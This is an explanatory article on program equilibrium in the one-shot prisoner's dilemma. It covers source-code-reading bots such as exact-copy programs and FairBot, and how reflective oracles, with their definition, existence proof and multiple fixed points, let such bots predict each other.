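# Reflective oracles and cooperative bots in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma

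## Why is it hard for two programs to cooperate by predicting each other?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story of two prisoners tempted to confess. When the same players meet repeatedly, they have a reason to cooperate because each can punish a defection in a later round, but a one-shot game has no later round.

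Since the 1980s, some game theorists and computer scientists have studied a version of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. A program can then base its move on a prediction of the other program's move. This is difficult because the other program may do the same, and each prediction would then depend on the other. One proposed solution is to use reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device.

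### The payoffs

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the following standard payoffs. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

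Many of the programs in this subject choose at random, so it helps to have the payoffs in terms of probabilities. Let one player cooperate with probability r and the other with probability q, each flipping a separate coin. The first player's expected payoff adds up the four cells, each weighted by its chance:

3rq + 0·r(1 − q) + 4(1 − r)q + 1·(1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + 3q − r.

The product terms cancel. Oesterheld gave a simple interpretation of the remaining formula in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player either defects, which raises their own payoff by 1, or cooperates, which raises the other player's payoff by 3. Because these two effects add, the formula also holds when the players' choices are correlated, as they may well be when one program's move depends on the other's.

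Here q is the probability that the bot under study cooperates, and r is the probability that its opponent does. The opponent's expected payoff is 1 + 3q − r, and the bot's is 1 + 3r − q. If q is fixed, the opponent does best at r = 0, which is the dominance argument again. What follows depends on finding bots for which q changes with r.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal. If both players have some chance of defecting, they can both raise their chance of cooperating by the same small amount d, and each gains 2d. An outcome is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when at least one player is certain to cooperate. This includes mutual cooperation, but also the outcome where one player gets 4 and the other gets 0, so Pareto-optimality does not guarantee a fair result.

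### Letting programs play

Anatol Rapoport gave an argument for cooperating anyway in 1966, which Howard (1988), *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, restates. The argument is that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, just as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the players should pick the better one. Critics reply that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defection still earns 1 more whatever the other has decided. Howard proposed to set aside the argument about free will and causation and study programs, for which "thinking alike" has an exact meaning. He took from Ken Binmore the idea of players who carry their Gödel numbers on their foreheads. A program's Gödel number encodes its full text.

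In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and outputs a move or a probability of cooperating. The players then collect the payoffs in the table. The simplest programs ignore their input, such as CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. These names come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). If players could submit only these two programs, the game would be the same as the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

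Tennenholtz (2004) named the solution concept in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Two DefectBots form one, since a player facing DefectBot expects 1 − r and can do no better than the 1 that DefectBot gets. Access to source code adds other equilibria, which are the ones of interest.

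### Cooperating with exact copies

Tennenholtz's example uses an idea he credits to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that can be read. His program compares the two submitted texts, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee had found the same solution in an unpublished 1984 article, Howard found it independently in 1988, and Oesterheld also credits Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 treatment.

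The program must recognise its own text, but it can't contain a complete copy of itself, because it would then have to be longer than itself. Howard solved this with a standard trick from mathematical logic, now commonly called quining. He wrote a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the candidate text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest of it is the same passage in quotation marks, a test that only the full text passes. Howard's appendix implements this in a 37-line BASIC program.

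When both players submit the exact-copy program, both cooperate and each earns 3. Suppose one of them switches to any other program at all. The texts now differ, the exact-copy program defects, and the player who switched expects 1 − r, which is at most 1. Switching loses at least 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Howard also imagined a tournament between five copies of this program and five DefectBots, in which every entrant plays every other once. Under the standard payoffs each DefectBot finishes with 9 points and each exact-copy program with 17. (Howard's own total was 13, because he set the reward for mutual cooperation at 2.)

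The dominance argument is still valid, but it compares moves while holding the opponent's move fixed. In the program game, a player who changes programs also changes what the opponent's program reads, which can change the opponent's move.

The exact-copy program is also unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with an opponent that defects against it. For programs that randomise, the natural extension is that the bot's probability of cooperating, q, is never higher than its opponent's, r. The bot's expected payoff exceeds the opponent's by 4(r − q), so an unexploitable bot never earns less on average than its opponent. Its expected payoff is also never below 1, the payoff of mutual defection.

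Tennenholtz's second theorem shows that mutual cooperation is only one of many equilibria in the program game, which is a reason not to read too much into its being an equilibrium. By the same method, players can sustain any pair of expected payoffs that independent randomisation can produce, as long as each player gets at least the 1 that defection guarantees. Both players submit the same program, which assigns each of them a probability of cooperating and defects if the other player's text differs. For example, the program could have one player always cooperate and the other cooperate half the time, for expected payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5, and neither would gain by deviating.

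The more practical weakness is that the programs compare texts. Howard saw that anyone could copy his program, insert a few extra spaces in one line and adjust the matching data line, and the result would recognise itself but not the original. The two would defect against each other although they follow the same policy. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of two programs, one of which reads "if the two are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if they differ, defect, else cooperate". LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard's and McAfee's programs would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote in BASIC and McAfee in the language of recursion theory.

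Players who talk beforehand can agree on a program text. Otherwise, a program could carry a list of acceptable partners or, as Howard suggested, compare only the subroutine that handles the prisoner's dilemma. Both changes somewhat widen the range of programs it can cooperate with. But Barasz and colleagues object that a list leaves all the reasoning about whom to trust to the programmer, who has to anticipate each partner. That seems hard to do when the programs are written independently, perhaps years apart.

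### Cooperating with whoever cooperates

A player is affected by the opponent's move, not by how the opponent's code is written. This suggests a program, usually called FairBot, that cooperates if the opponent will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. FairBot would cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot, regardless of the spacing in their code or the programming language used.

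If FairBot's predictions were always right, it would also give its opponent an incentive to cooperate. Its move would match the opponent's, so q would equal r, and the opponent's payoff of 1 + 3q − r would become 1 + 2r. The opponent would then get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. No opponent could exploit FairBot, since it would never cooperate with a defector.

FairBot needs to know what its opponent will do, and the obvious way to find out is to run the opponent's program. This works against CooperateBot or DefectBot, but it fails when two FairBots that use this method, A and B, play each other. To choose its move, A runs B's code with A's own code as the input. B's code begins by running A's code, so the simulated B starts a simulated A, which starts another simulated B, and so on. No simulation ever returns a move, so neither program ever makes one. More computing power does not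 help, because the chain of simulations is infinite.

Howard also ran into this regress, and required every program in his tournament to answer within a fixed time. He suggested, among other programs, one that simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the opponent's move if the simulation finishes, and defects if it does not. Programs with a larger N can then predict programs with a smaller N, and there is no largest N. But the method fails between equals. To predict its own copy, a program would have to simulate the copy's entire run, which takes as many steps as its own, and then still act on the result. Both copies therefore run out of steps and defect, which is the outcome FairBot was meant to avoid.

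No program that always halts can correctly predict the move of every program that halts, even if it analyzes the opponent's code instead of running it. Suppose that a program called Predict could do this. Then anyone could write a contrary program that calls Predict on its own code and makes the opposite move. If Predict returns "cooperate", the contrary program defects, and if Predict returns "defect", it cooperates. Predict is therefore wrong about a program that halts, so no such program as Predict can exist. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) reduces the paradox to a program that returns 0 if it returns 1 and returns 1 otherwise.

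Ordinary self-interest can lead a program to do the opposite of what another program predicts. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second foresees this and plays tails. But the first foresees that too and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that it plays tails leads to a similar contradiction. Binmore (1987) made the general point in *Modeling Rational Players*, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He wrote that a universal computer can predict the other machine, but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

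FairBot against its own copy is a more hopeful case, because consistent predictions exist. Two players who both follow the rule "do the same as the other" can satisfy it by both cooperating or both defecting, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rule doesn't determine which. If one player instead follows the rule "do the opposite", no pair of definite moves satisfies both rules. A prediction can thus fail because no answer is consistent or because more than one is. The impossibility argument rules out a predictor that handles every program, but a narrower method might still handle FairBot against FairBot. Proof-based FairBot tries such a method, cooperating only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates.

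The other approach is to strengthen the predictor. Logicians often imagine a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A player with this device could predict any ordinary program by checking whether it halts and, if so, running it to the end. In a symmetric game, however, the opponent also has the device. The opponent is then a program that consults a halting oracle, and as Fallenstein and colleagues observe, the device gives no general way to predict such programs. A stronger oracle that could predict them would still give no general way to predict programs that consulted the stronger oracle.

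So the players need an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. The contrary program makes this impossible if every answer must be deterministic. Classical game theory avoids the contradiction in matching pennies by letting players randomise, and in the only equilibrium each player chooses heads with probability one half. A reflective oracle similarly answers some questions at random.

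## What is a reflective oracle, and why does one exist?

Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective oracle by starting from Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of computer programs, and adding two instructions. One flips a coin that comes up heads with any chosen rational probability, and the other calls an oracle O, whose answers may also be random. A Turing machine with these instructions is called a probabilistic oracle machine. In the prisoner's dilemma, a machine cooperates by outputting 1 and defects by outputting 0.

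### The definition

A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For now, M must be a machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if its answers meet two conditions for every query:

- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
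- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

Here P(M = 1) is the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with this same oracle. If that probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer 1, answer 0, or choose between them with any probabilities. An answer of 1 therefore means only that P(M = 1) is at least p, and an answer of 0 means only that it is at most p.

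When a bot queries the oracle about its opponent, M is the opponent's program with the bot's source code filled in as the input. The opponent may contain a similar query about the bot. This causes no infinite regress, because neither program runs the other and each only passes the text of a program to the oracle.

Separate calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when they concern the same pair (M, p). A machine that repeats a query may get a different answer if M's probability is exactly p, and two players who make the same query can't use the oracle's random answers as a shared source of randomness. Because the calls are independent, the probability that the oracle answers 1 on each query describes it completely.

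### Programs that contradict their own prediction

The contrary program that defeats every deterministic predictor has a counterpart here, the liar machine:

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5)

The machine M queries the oracle on whether M will output 1 with probability above one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M outputs 1 when the answer is 0, so P(M = 1) = 1 − x.

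Suppose that 1 − x is above 0.5. The oracle must then always answer 1, which makes x equal to 1 and 1 − x equal to 0, a contradiction. Suppose instead that 1 − x is below 0.5. The oracle must then always answer 0, so the machine always outputs 1, another contradiction. So x must be 0.5. The oracle answers with a fair coin flip, which it is allowed to do because the machine's probability of outputting 1 is then exactly at the threshold. Fallenstein and colleagues give this as a consistent solution, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that every reflective oracle must answer the liar machine this way.

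The oracle's answer is random only at this threshold. If another program queries whether the liar machine outputs 1 with probability above 0.4, the oracle always answers 1, and for 0.6 it always answers 0. The coin also need not be fair. A liar machine with a threshold of 0.3 must output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 to its query with probability 0.7.

The same reasoning works for two players. Threshold FairBot cooperates if the oracle says that its opponent cooperates with probability above one half, and otherwise defects. Suppose that it plays a contrary bot, which asks the same question about its own opponent and does the opposite of the oracle's answer:

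FairBot = O(ContraryBot, 0.5)

ContraryBot = 1 − O(FairBot, 0.5)

FairBot tries to match its opponent's move and the contrary bot tries to mismatch it, as in matching pennies, so no pair of definite moves is consistent. Let q be FairBot's probability of cooperating and r the contrary bot's. If r were above 1/2, the oracle would report this to FairBot, and q would be 1. The contrary bot would then always defect, making r 0. If r were below 1/2, q would be 0 and the contrary bot would always cooperate, making r 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be exactly 1/2.

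The oracle may give FairBot any mixture of answers when r is one half, so r alone does not determine q. But r would be 0 if q were above one half and 1 if q were below it, so q must also be one half. Each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3/2 − 1/2 = 2, halfway between the payoffs of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Neither program contains a coin flip, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

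### Estimating and copying a probability

With a single query, a bot can find out only whether its opponent's probability of cooperating is above or below a threshold, but it can narrow the probability down by binary search. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability 0.7. The bot first asks about 0.5 and gets the answer 1, so the probability is between 0.5 and 1. It then asks about the midpoint, 0.75, and gets 0. The next three midpoints are 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.71875, and the answers are 1, 1 and 0. These five queries narrow the probability to between 0.6875 and 0.71875.

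Each question halves the interval, so ten questions reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original length. The forum post *reflective oracles and superationality* notes that finding a probability to within δ takes on the order of log(1/δ) questions. The search also works if a midpoint equals the probability. The oracle may then answer at random, but the probability is an endpoint of both halves, so later answers close in on it whichever half the bot keeps.

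Some bots need an exact probability. The copying bot, for example, cooperates with the same probability that the oracle reports for its opponent. It can't find this probability by binary search and then flip a coin with that bias, because the search would never end for some probabilities, such as irrational ones, and stopping early would leave an error.

The bot can avoid the problem by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and cooperating if U is below r. Since this happens with probability r, q is exactly equal to r. In each round, the bot queries the oracle to find which half of the current interval contains r, and flips a fair coin to decide which half contains U. If the halves differ, they show which number is smaller, and the bot can stop. If they are the same, the bot repeats the procedure within that half.

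Each round has a one-half chance of being the last, so the bot needs two rounds on average. The chance that it needs more than ten is 1 in 1,024, and that it never stops is zero. For r = 0.7, the bot cooperates in the first round with probability 1/2, in the third with probability 1/8, in the fourth with probability 1/16, and so on through the binary digits of 0.7, for a total probability of 0.7.

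Random answers cause no problem here either. If r is exactly one half, the oracle may place it in either half in the first round. If it places r in the upper half, the bot cooperates in that round with probability one half and defects if the procedure continues. If it places r in the lower half, the bot defects in that round with probability one half and cooperates if the procedure continues. Either way, the bot cooperates with total probability one half.

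So two copying bots can play each other and still make a move, whereas two FairBots that simulate each other run forever. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes an equivalent procedure. In each round, the machine flips a fair coin and either outputs the oracle's answer at the current midpoint or moves to the half the answer indicates.

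### Opponents that may never halt

The two reflection conditions cover only machines that halt with probability 1, and a bot may meet an opponent that does not. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore also give a stronger version. The first condition stays the same, and the second becomes:

- If P(M = 0) > 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If a machine always halts with output 0 or 1, then P(M = 0) = 1 − P(M = 1), so this version is equivalent to the original condition. The versions differ if, for example, a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must then answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. The conditions do not constrain its answer for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5.

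*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition that makes the answers in this gap consistent with each other. Each machine has a single value, here somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and the oracle answers 1 for all thresholds below the value and 0 for all thresholds above it. In effect, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. A copying bot that faces this machine still halts, and it cooperates with probability equal to the machine's value.

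If a machine never halts, its value can be anything from 0 to 1, so the oracle's answer about two FairBots that simulate each other would carry no information. Programs also cannot use a reflective oracle as a halting oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) derives this from the fact that a computable process can approximate some reflective oracle in the limit.

### How the definition developed

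Most of this work first appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a discussion site for researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The researchers originally wanted to describe ideal reasoners that can reason about a world containing other reasoners as powerful as themselves. The first post, Benja Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014), used sentences of formal logic instead of programs. Paul Christiano commented that he and Scott Aaronson had discussed a version closer to computer science in March 2013, and that he and Jessica Taylor had then worked it out.

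Fallenstein's next version used oracle machines. According to Taylor's summary of the posts, *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015), that oracle had to answer 0 about any program that might fail to halt with some oracle. This rule complicated Fallenstein's intended application, a form of Solomonoff induction, because Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by weighing all the programs that could have produced it, and many of those programs never halt.

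In January 2015, *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2015) dropped the rule and let the oracle fill in the missing probabilities arbitrarily. The post also allowed questions about programs that output a whole stream of bits. A later post, *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, went back to single bits, because a program can take the earlier bits as input and output only the next one. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* then announced two papers, one on game theory, which contains the definition given here, and one on Solomonoff induction.

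### Why a reflective oracle exists

We still have to prove that such an oracle exists, which means showing that a single set of answers can be right about every machine. The liar machine has a consistent answer, but there are infinitely many machines, and the answers about each may depend on the answers about many others.

To look for such answers, we can start with any oracle, work out how every machine would behave with it, and write down the true answers about that behaviour. This gives a new oracle that is right about machines using the old one. An oracle is reflective if it is a fixed point of this correction, meaning that the correction can leave it unchanged.

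For the liar machine's question, a single number x describes the oracle. If x is below 0.5, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time, so the corrected value is 1. If x is above 0.5, the corrected value is 0. If x is exactly 0.5, any value from 0 to 1 is acceptable. A graph of the corrected values against x runs along height 1, drops vertically at 0.5, and continues along height 0. A fixed point is a point where the graph meets the diagonal, since the old and corrected values are equal there. They meet in the middle of the vertical drop, at x = 0.5.

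Fallenstein and colleagues extend this argument to all machines at once, using two functions. The first, query(M, p), is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and the second, eval(M), is meant to be the probability that M outputs 1. At the start, the two functions can take any values from 0 to 1 and need not be consistent.

The correction then takes an old pair of functions and returns a set of acceptable new pairs. In an acceptable pair, the new query(M, p) must be 1 if the old eval(M) is above p and 0 if it is below p, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The new eval values must follow from looking one step ahead. To allow this, the proof treats a partly run machine as a machine in its own right, so that each step leads from one machine to another.

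| First step of M | New value of eval(M) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary step that leads to N | eval(N) |
| A coin flip that leads to N with probability c and otherwise to N′ | c·eval(N) + (1 − c)·eval(N′) |
| A call about (M′, p) that leads to N on answer 0 and to N′ on answer 1 | (1 − x)·eval(N) + x·eval(N′), where x = query(M′, p) |
| Halting with output 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 respectively |
| Halting with any other output | Any number from 0 to 1 |

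The liar machine outputs 1 on one answer and 0 on the other, so the third row gives (1 − x)·1 + x·0 = 1 − x, as before.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinite-dimensional spaces in 1952, gives conditions under which a set-valued map like this has a fixed point, meaning a point that belongs to the set the map assigns to it. As Benya_Fallenstein states it, the theorem requires a non-empty, convex and compact set A in a locally convex topological vector space. The map must assign to every point of A a non-empty, convex and compact subset of A, and the map's graph must be closed. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. It is compact, roughly, if sequences of its points can't go off to infinity or converge to something outside it.

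In this proof, a point of A is a pair of functions, which amounts to an infinite list of numbers from 0 to 1. The average of two such lists is another such list, so A is convex. A is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, a standard result in topology.

Each rule for the new pair either fixes one number in its list or lets that number be anything from 0 to 1. The rules can't conflict, because what each one requires depends only on the old list. The acceptable new pairs therefore form a box in which some coordinates are fixed and the others range over the whole interval. This box is non-empty, closed and convex, and it is compact because it is a closed subset of A.

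The remaining condition is that the graph is closed. This means that if a sequence of old pairs converges, and a sequence of new pairs, each acceptable for the corresponding old pair, also converges, then the limit of the new pairs is acceptable for the limit of the old ones. The eval rules satisfy this condition because they use only sums and products, which preserve limits.

For the query rules, suppose that eval(M) is above p in the limit. Then it is above p from some point in the sequence onwards, so the new query values are all 1 from that point and their limit is 1, as required. The same argument works below p. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, any query value is acceptable. Benya_Fallenstein notes that checking sequences is enough because there are only countably many machines and rational thresholds, which makes the lists countable. Cole Wyeth added in a comment on the post that the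 closed-graph form of the theorem technically also needs a metrizable space, meaning one whose topology comes from some measure of distance. Countable lists of real numbers form such a space, but longer lists might not.

The theorem gives a pair of functions that is acceptable for itself. Acceptability only makes the eval values consistent from one step to the next, so we must still show that they are the machines' real probabilities. By induction on the number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps. As T grows, these bounds approach P(M = 1) and 1 − P(M = 0). If M always halts with output 0 or 1, the bounds meet and eval(M) equals P(M = 1), so the rules for query values become the two reflection conditions. If M may run forever, eval(M) lies between the bounds and serves as the single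 value in Kusum's definition.

The proof depends on the oracle's freedom to randomise when a probability equals the threshold p. If the definition required the answer 0 in that case, the graph would not be closed, because a sequence of eval values could approach p from above, with the correct answer 1 at every stage, while the limit required the answer 0. If the oracle could choose either answer but could not randomise, the graph would be closed, but the only acceptable values would be 0 and 1, which do not form a convex set. The theorem's conclusion also fails in both cases, because the oracle's only consistent answer about the liar machine is a fair coin flip, which both changes rule out.

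### Building an oracle from a game

Game theorists use the same kind of fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues also show that this result alone is enough to construct an oracle for a finite list of queries. Each machine in those queries may ask the oracle only questions on the list, and may call it at most B times, for some fixed number B.

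For each query (M, p), the game has a main player who chooses the oracle's answer. Choosing 0 earns p, and choosing 1 earns P(M = 1) on average. In equilibrium, the main player must choose 1 if P(M = 1) is above p and 0 if it is below p, and can randomize if the two are equal, which is exactly what the reflection conditions require of the oracle.

P(M = 1) depends on the oracle's answers. If M makes the same query twice and outputs 1 only when both answers are 1, then P(M = 1) is x², where x is the probability of the answer 1. A player who makes one choice can't supply two independent answers. The game therefore includes B copy players for each query, and their choices represent the answers to separate calls.

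An auxiliary player keeps each copy player's probability equal to the main player's. The copy player earns 1 by matching the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player earns 1 when it matches the main player and the copy player does not. Let x be the main player's probability of choosing 1, and c the copy player's. The auxiliary player then expects c(1 − x) from choosing 0 and x(1 − c) from choosing 1. If c were above x, the auxiliary player would always choose 0. The copy player would match it, making c equal to 0, which cannot be above x. A similar contradiction follows if c is below x, so c must equal x.

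With n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players. The liar machine needs three. Its main player earns 0.5 by choosing 0, and by choosing 1 earns 1 if the copy player chose 0 and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, the main player and the copy player both choose 1 half the time. Threshold FairBot against the contrary bot involves two queries, with one call by each machine, so that game has six players. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers in these cases. (There is also a link in the other direction, from reflective oracles to Nash equilibria, when the players maximise expected payoff.)

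### More than one reflective oracle

The theorem guarantees at least one reflective oracle, but not that there is only one. Consider a machine that outputs what the oracle predicts:

M = O(M, 0.5)

If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine also outputs 1 with probability x. The oracle can always answer 1, because the machine then always outputs 1 and the answer is true. It can also always answer 0, because the machine then always outputs 0 and the answer is again true. Finally, it can flip a fair coin, because the machine's probability of outputting 1 is then exactly the threshold of one half. No other value of x works. If x were 0.7, for instance, the machine's probability would be above one half, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time.

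Fallenstein and colleagues prove that even if the oracle's answers to some queries are fixed in advance, there are answers to all the others that meet the reflection conditions. Fixing the answer to this query at 0, one half or 1 therefore gives three different reflective oracles. There are infinitely many more, because adding a blank space to the program's code makes it a different machine, and the same oracle can predict 1 for one version and 0 for another.

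Oracles can also differ in their answers about machines that never consult them. Suppose threshold FairBot plays a bot that flips a fair coin to decide whether to cooperate. The bot's probability of cooperating is exactly one half, so the oracle may give FairBot any mixture of answers, and FairBot may cooperate with any probability from 0 to 1.

A claim about how a bot behaves with a reflective oracle may therefore hold for all such oracles or only some. Threshold FairBot and the contrary bot each cooperate half the time with any reflective oracle they share. But the machine that outputs its own prediction may always output 1 with one oracle and never with another.

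## What happens when FairBot asks the oracle about its own copy?

Threshold FairBot and the copying bot extend FairBot's rule to opponents that might cooperate or defect. Threshold FairBot asks whether the opponent's probability of cooperating is above one half, and the copying bot cooperates with the same probability as its opponent.

Both bots behave as FairBot should against the simplest opponents. CooperateBot has r = 1, so both bots cooperate with it and each player earns 3. DefectBot has r = 0, so both bots defect and each player earns 1. Every reflective oracle gives these results, because neither bot queries it with a threshold of exactly 0 or 1.

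Each bot also makes a move against its own copy, but its source code no longer determines what that move will be.

### Two threshold FairBots

Let A and B be two threshold FairBots that play each other:

A = O(B, 0.5)

B = O(A, 0.5)

Let q be A's probability of cooperating and r be B's. There are three cases:

- If r is above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 to A's query, so q is 1. The oracle must then also answer 1 to B's query, so r is 1. This is consistent, and the fixed point is (1, 1).
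- If r is below 1/2, the oracle must answer 0 to A's query, so q is 0. It must then answer 0 to B's query, so r is 0 and the fixed point is (0, 0).
- If r is exactly 1/2, the oracle may give A any mixture of answers. But if q were above 1/2, r would be 1, and if q were below 1/2, r would be 0. So q must also be 1/2, and the fixed point is (½, ½).

A's expected payoff is 1 + 3r − q, which is 3 at (1, 1), 1 at (0, 0) and 2 at (½, ½). B's payoffs are the same.

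At (½, ½) the bots often make different moves, because the oracle's answers to their separate calls are independent. They both cooperate in a quarter of games and both defect in another quarter. In the remaining half, one bot earns 4 and the other earns 0.

If A and B have identical source code, each is the machine M = O(M, 0.5), which outputs the oracle's prediction of its own output. The case analysis doesn't assume identical code, so it gives the same three fixed points for two threshold FairBots written in different programming languages.

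The definition of a reflective oracle requires only that the oracle's answers be true of the machines that use them, and the answers at (½, ½) meet this condition, as do those at (0, 0) and (1, 1). If both bots became slightly more likely to cooperate than at (½, ½), each would respond by cooperating every time, and if they became slightly less likely to, each would respond by defecting every time. This instability would matter if the players reached their probabilities by gradual adjustment, but the definition involves no such process.

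### Two copying bots

For two copying bots, the conditions are q = r and r = q. These are the same equation, so every pair (q, q) is a fixed point, from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3q − q = 1 + 2q, which ranges from 1 to 3.

There is a reflective oracle for each of these fixed points. For q = 0.7, suppose the oracle answers 1 to every query about either bot with a threshold below 0.7, and 0 to every query with a threshold above 0.7. Each bot then cooperates with probability 0.7, which makes all these answers true. The bots ask only about each other, so the oracle's other answers can't affect them, and by the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues about answers fixed in advance, those other answers can be chosen so that the whole oracle is reflective. The same construction works for any other probability.

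When a threshold FairBot plays a copying bot, the possible pairs of cooperation probabilities are again (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1). The copying bot cooperates with the same probability as the threshold FairBot, which can then cooperate only with probability 0, ½ or 1.

### The oracle determines the outcome

Mutual cooperation is therefore possible for both kinds of bot, but neither kind guarantees it. Two FairBots always cooperate under one reflective oracle and always defect under another. In the second case, each bot defects because the oracle tells it, correctly, that the other will defect.

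Even with a single oracle, the outcome can change if one bot's code gains a blank space. FairBot's rule ignores the wording of its opponent's code, but the oracle may still choose a different fixed point when the wording changes.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, study players who must form beliefs about each other's strategies over an infinitely long game. They write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for these beliefs. Bots that use the same oracle also share a fixed point, so one can't be led to expect cooperation while the other is led to expect defection. This rules out (1, 0) as an outcome for two threshold FairBots or two copying bots, but their shared expectations can still be bad for both.

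Game theorists encountered this ambiguity before reflective oracles existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote the 1988 paper) avoided it by arranging conditional strategies in levels. At the bottom level, each player cooperates or defects. At the next level, Column chooses one of four rules for responding to Row's move: always cooperate, always defect, imitate Row, or do the opposite. One level higher, Row chooses a response to each of Column's four rules. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, in which Column imitates Row, and Row cooperates if Column's rule is imitation and defects otherwise.

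This works because each strategy responds only to strategies from a lower level, so the predictions are not circular. But the two players now need different strategies, and the Encyclopedia article asks how they would decide who imitates and who responds to the imitation. Two copies of FairBot follow the same rule and respond directly to each other, which makes the predictions circular again. The article also suggests that a successful program should be able to move against many other programs, including its own copies, and get valuable outcomes. The oracle ensures that FairBot can move, but whether it gets a valuable outcome against its copy depends on which oracle the players have.

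Proof-based FairBot does not have this problem. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that two copies will cooperate if they search long enough for proofs. The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes losing this guarantee as a drawback of MIRI's move from proofs to predictions, and notes that more than one set of predictions can be accurate for the same pair of strategies.

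We could look for an oracle that selects good fixed points, or change the bot so that the bad fixed points disappear. Changing the bot would work with any reflective oracle, but it matters a great deal whether we start from the threshold rule or the copying rule.

### Exploiting the threshold rule

Threshold FairBot treats an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.51 the same as one that always cooperates. Suppose the opponent cooperates with this probability regardless of FairBot's code. The oracle must answer 1, so FairBot always cooperates. The opponent's expected payoff is 1 + 3 − 0.51 = 3.49, and FairBot's is 1 + 3(0.51) − 1 = 1.53.

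The opponent can do slightly better by cooperating with a probability closer to ½. If that probability is ½ + d, for some small positive d, the opponent earns 3.5 − d and FairBot earns 1.5 + 3d. A probability of exactly ½ doesn't guarantee the opponent 3.5, because the oracle's answer may then make FairBot defect, in which case the opponent earns only 0.5.

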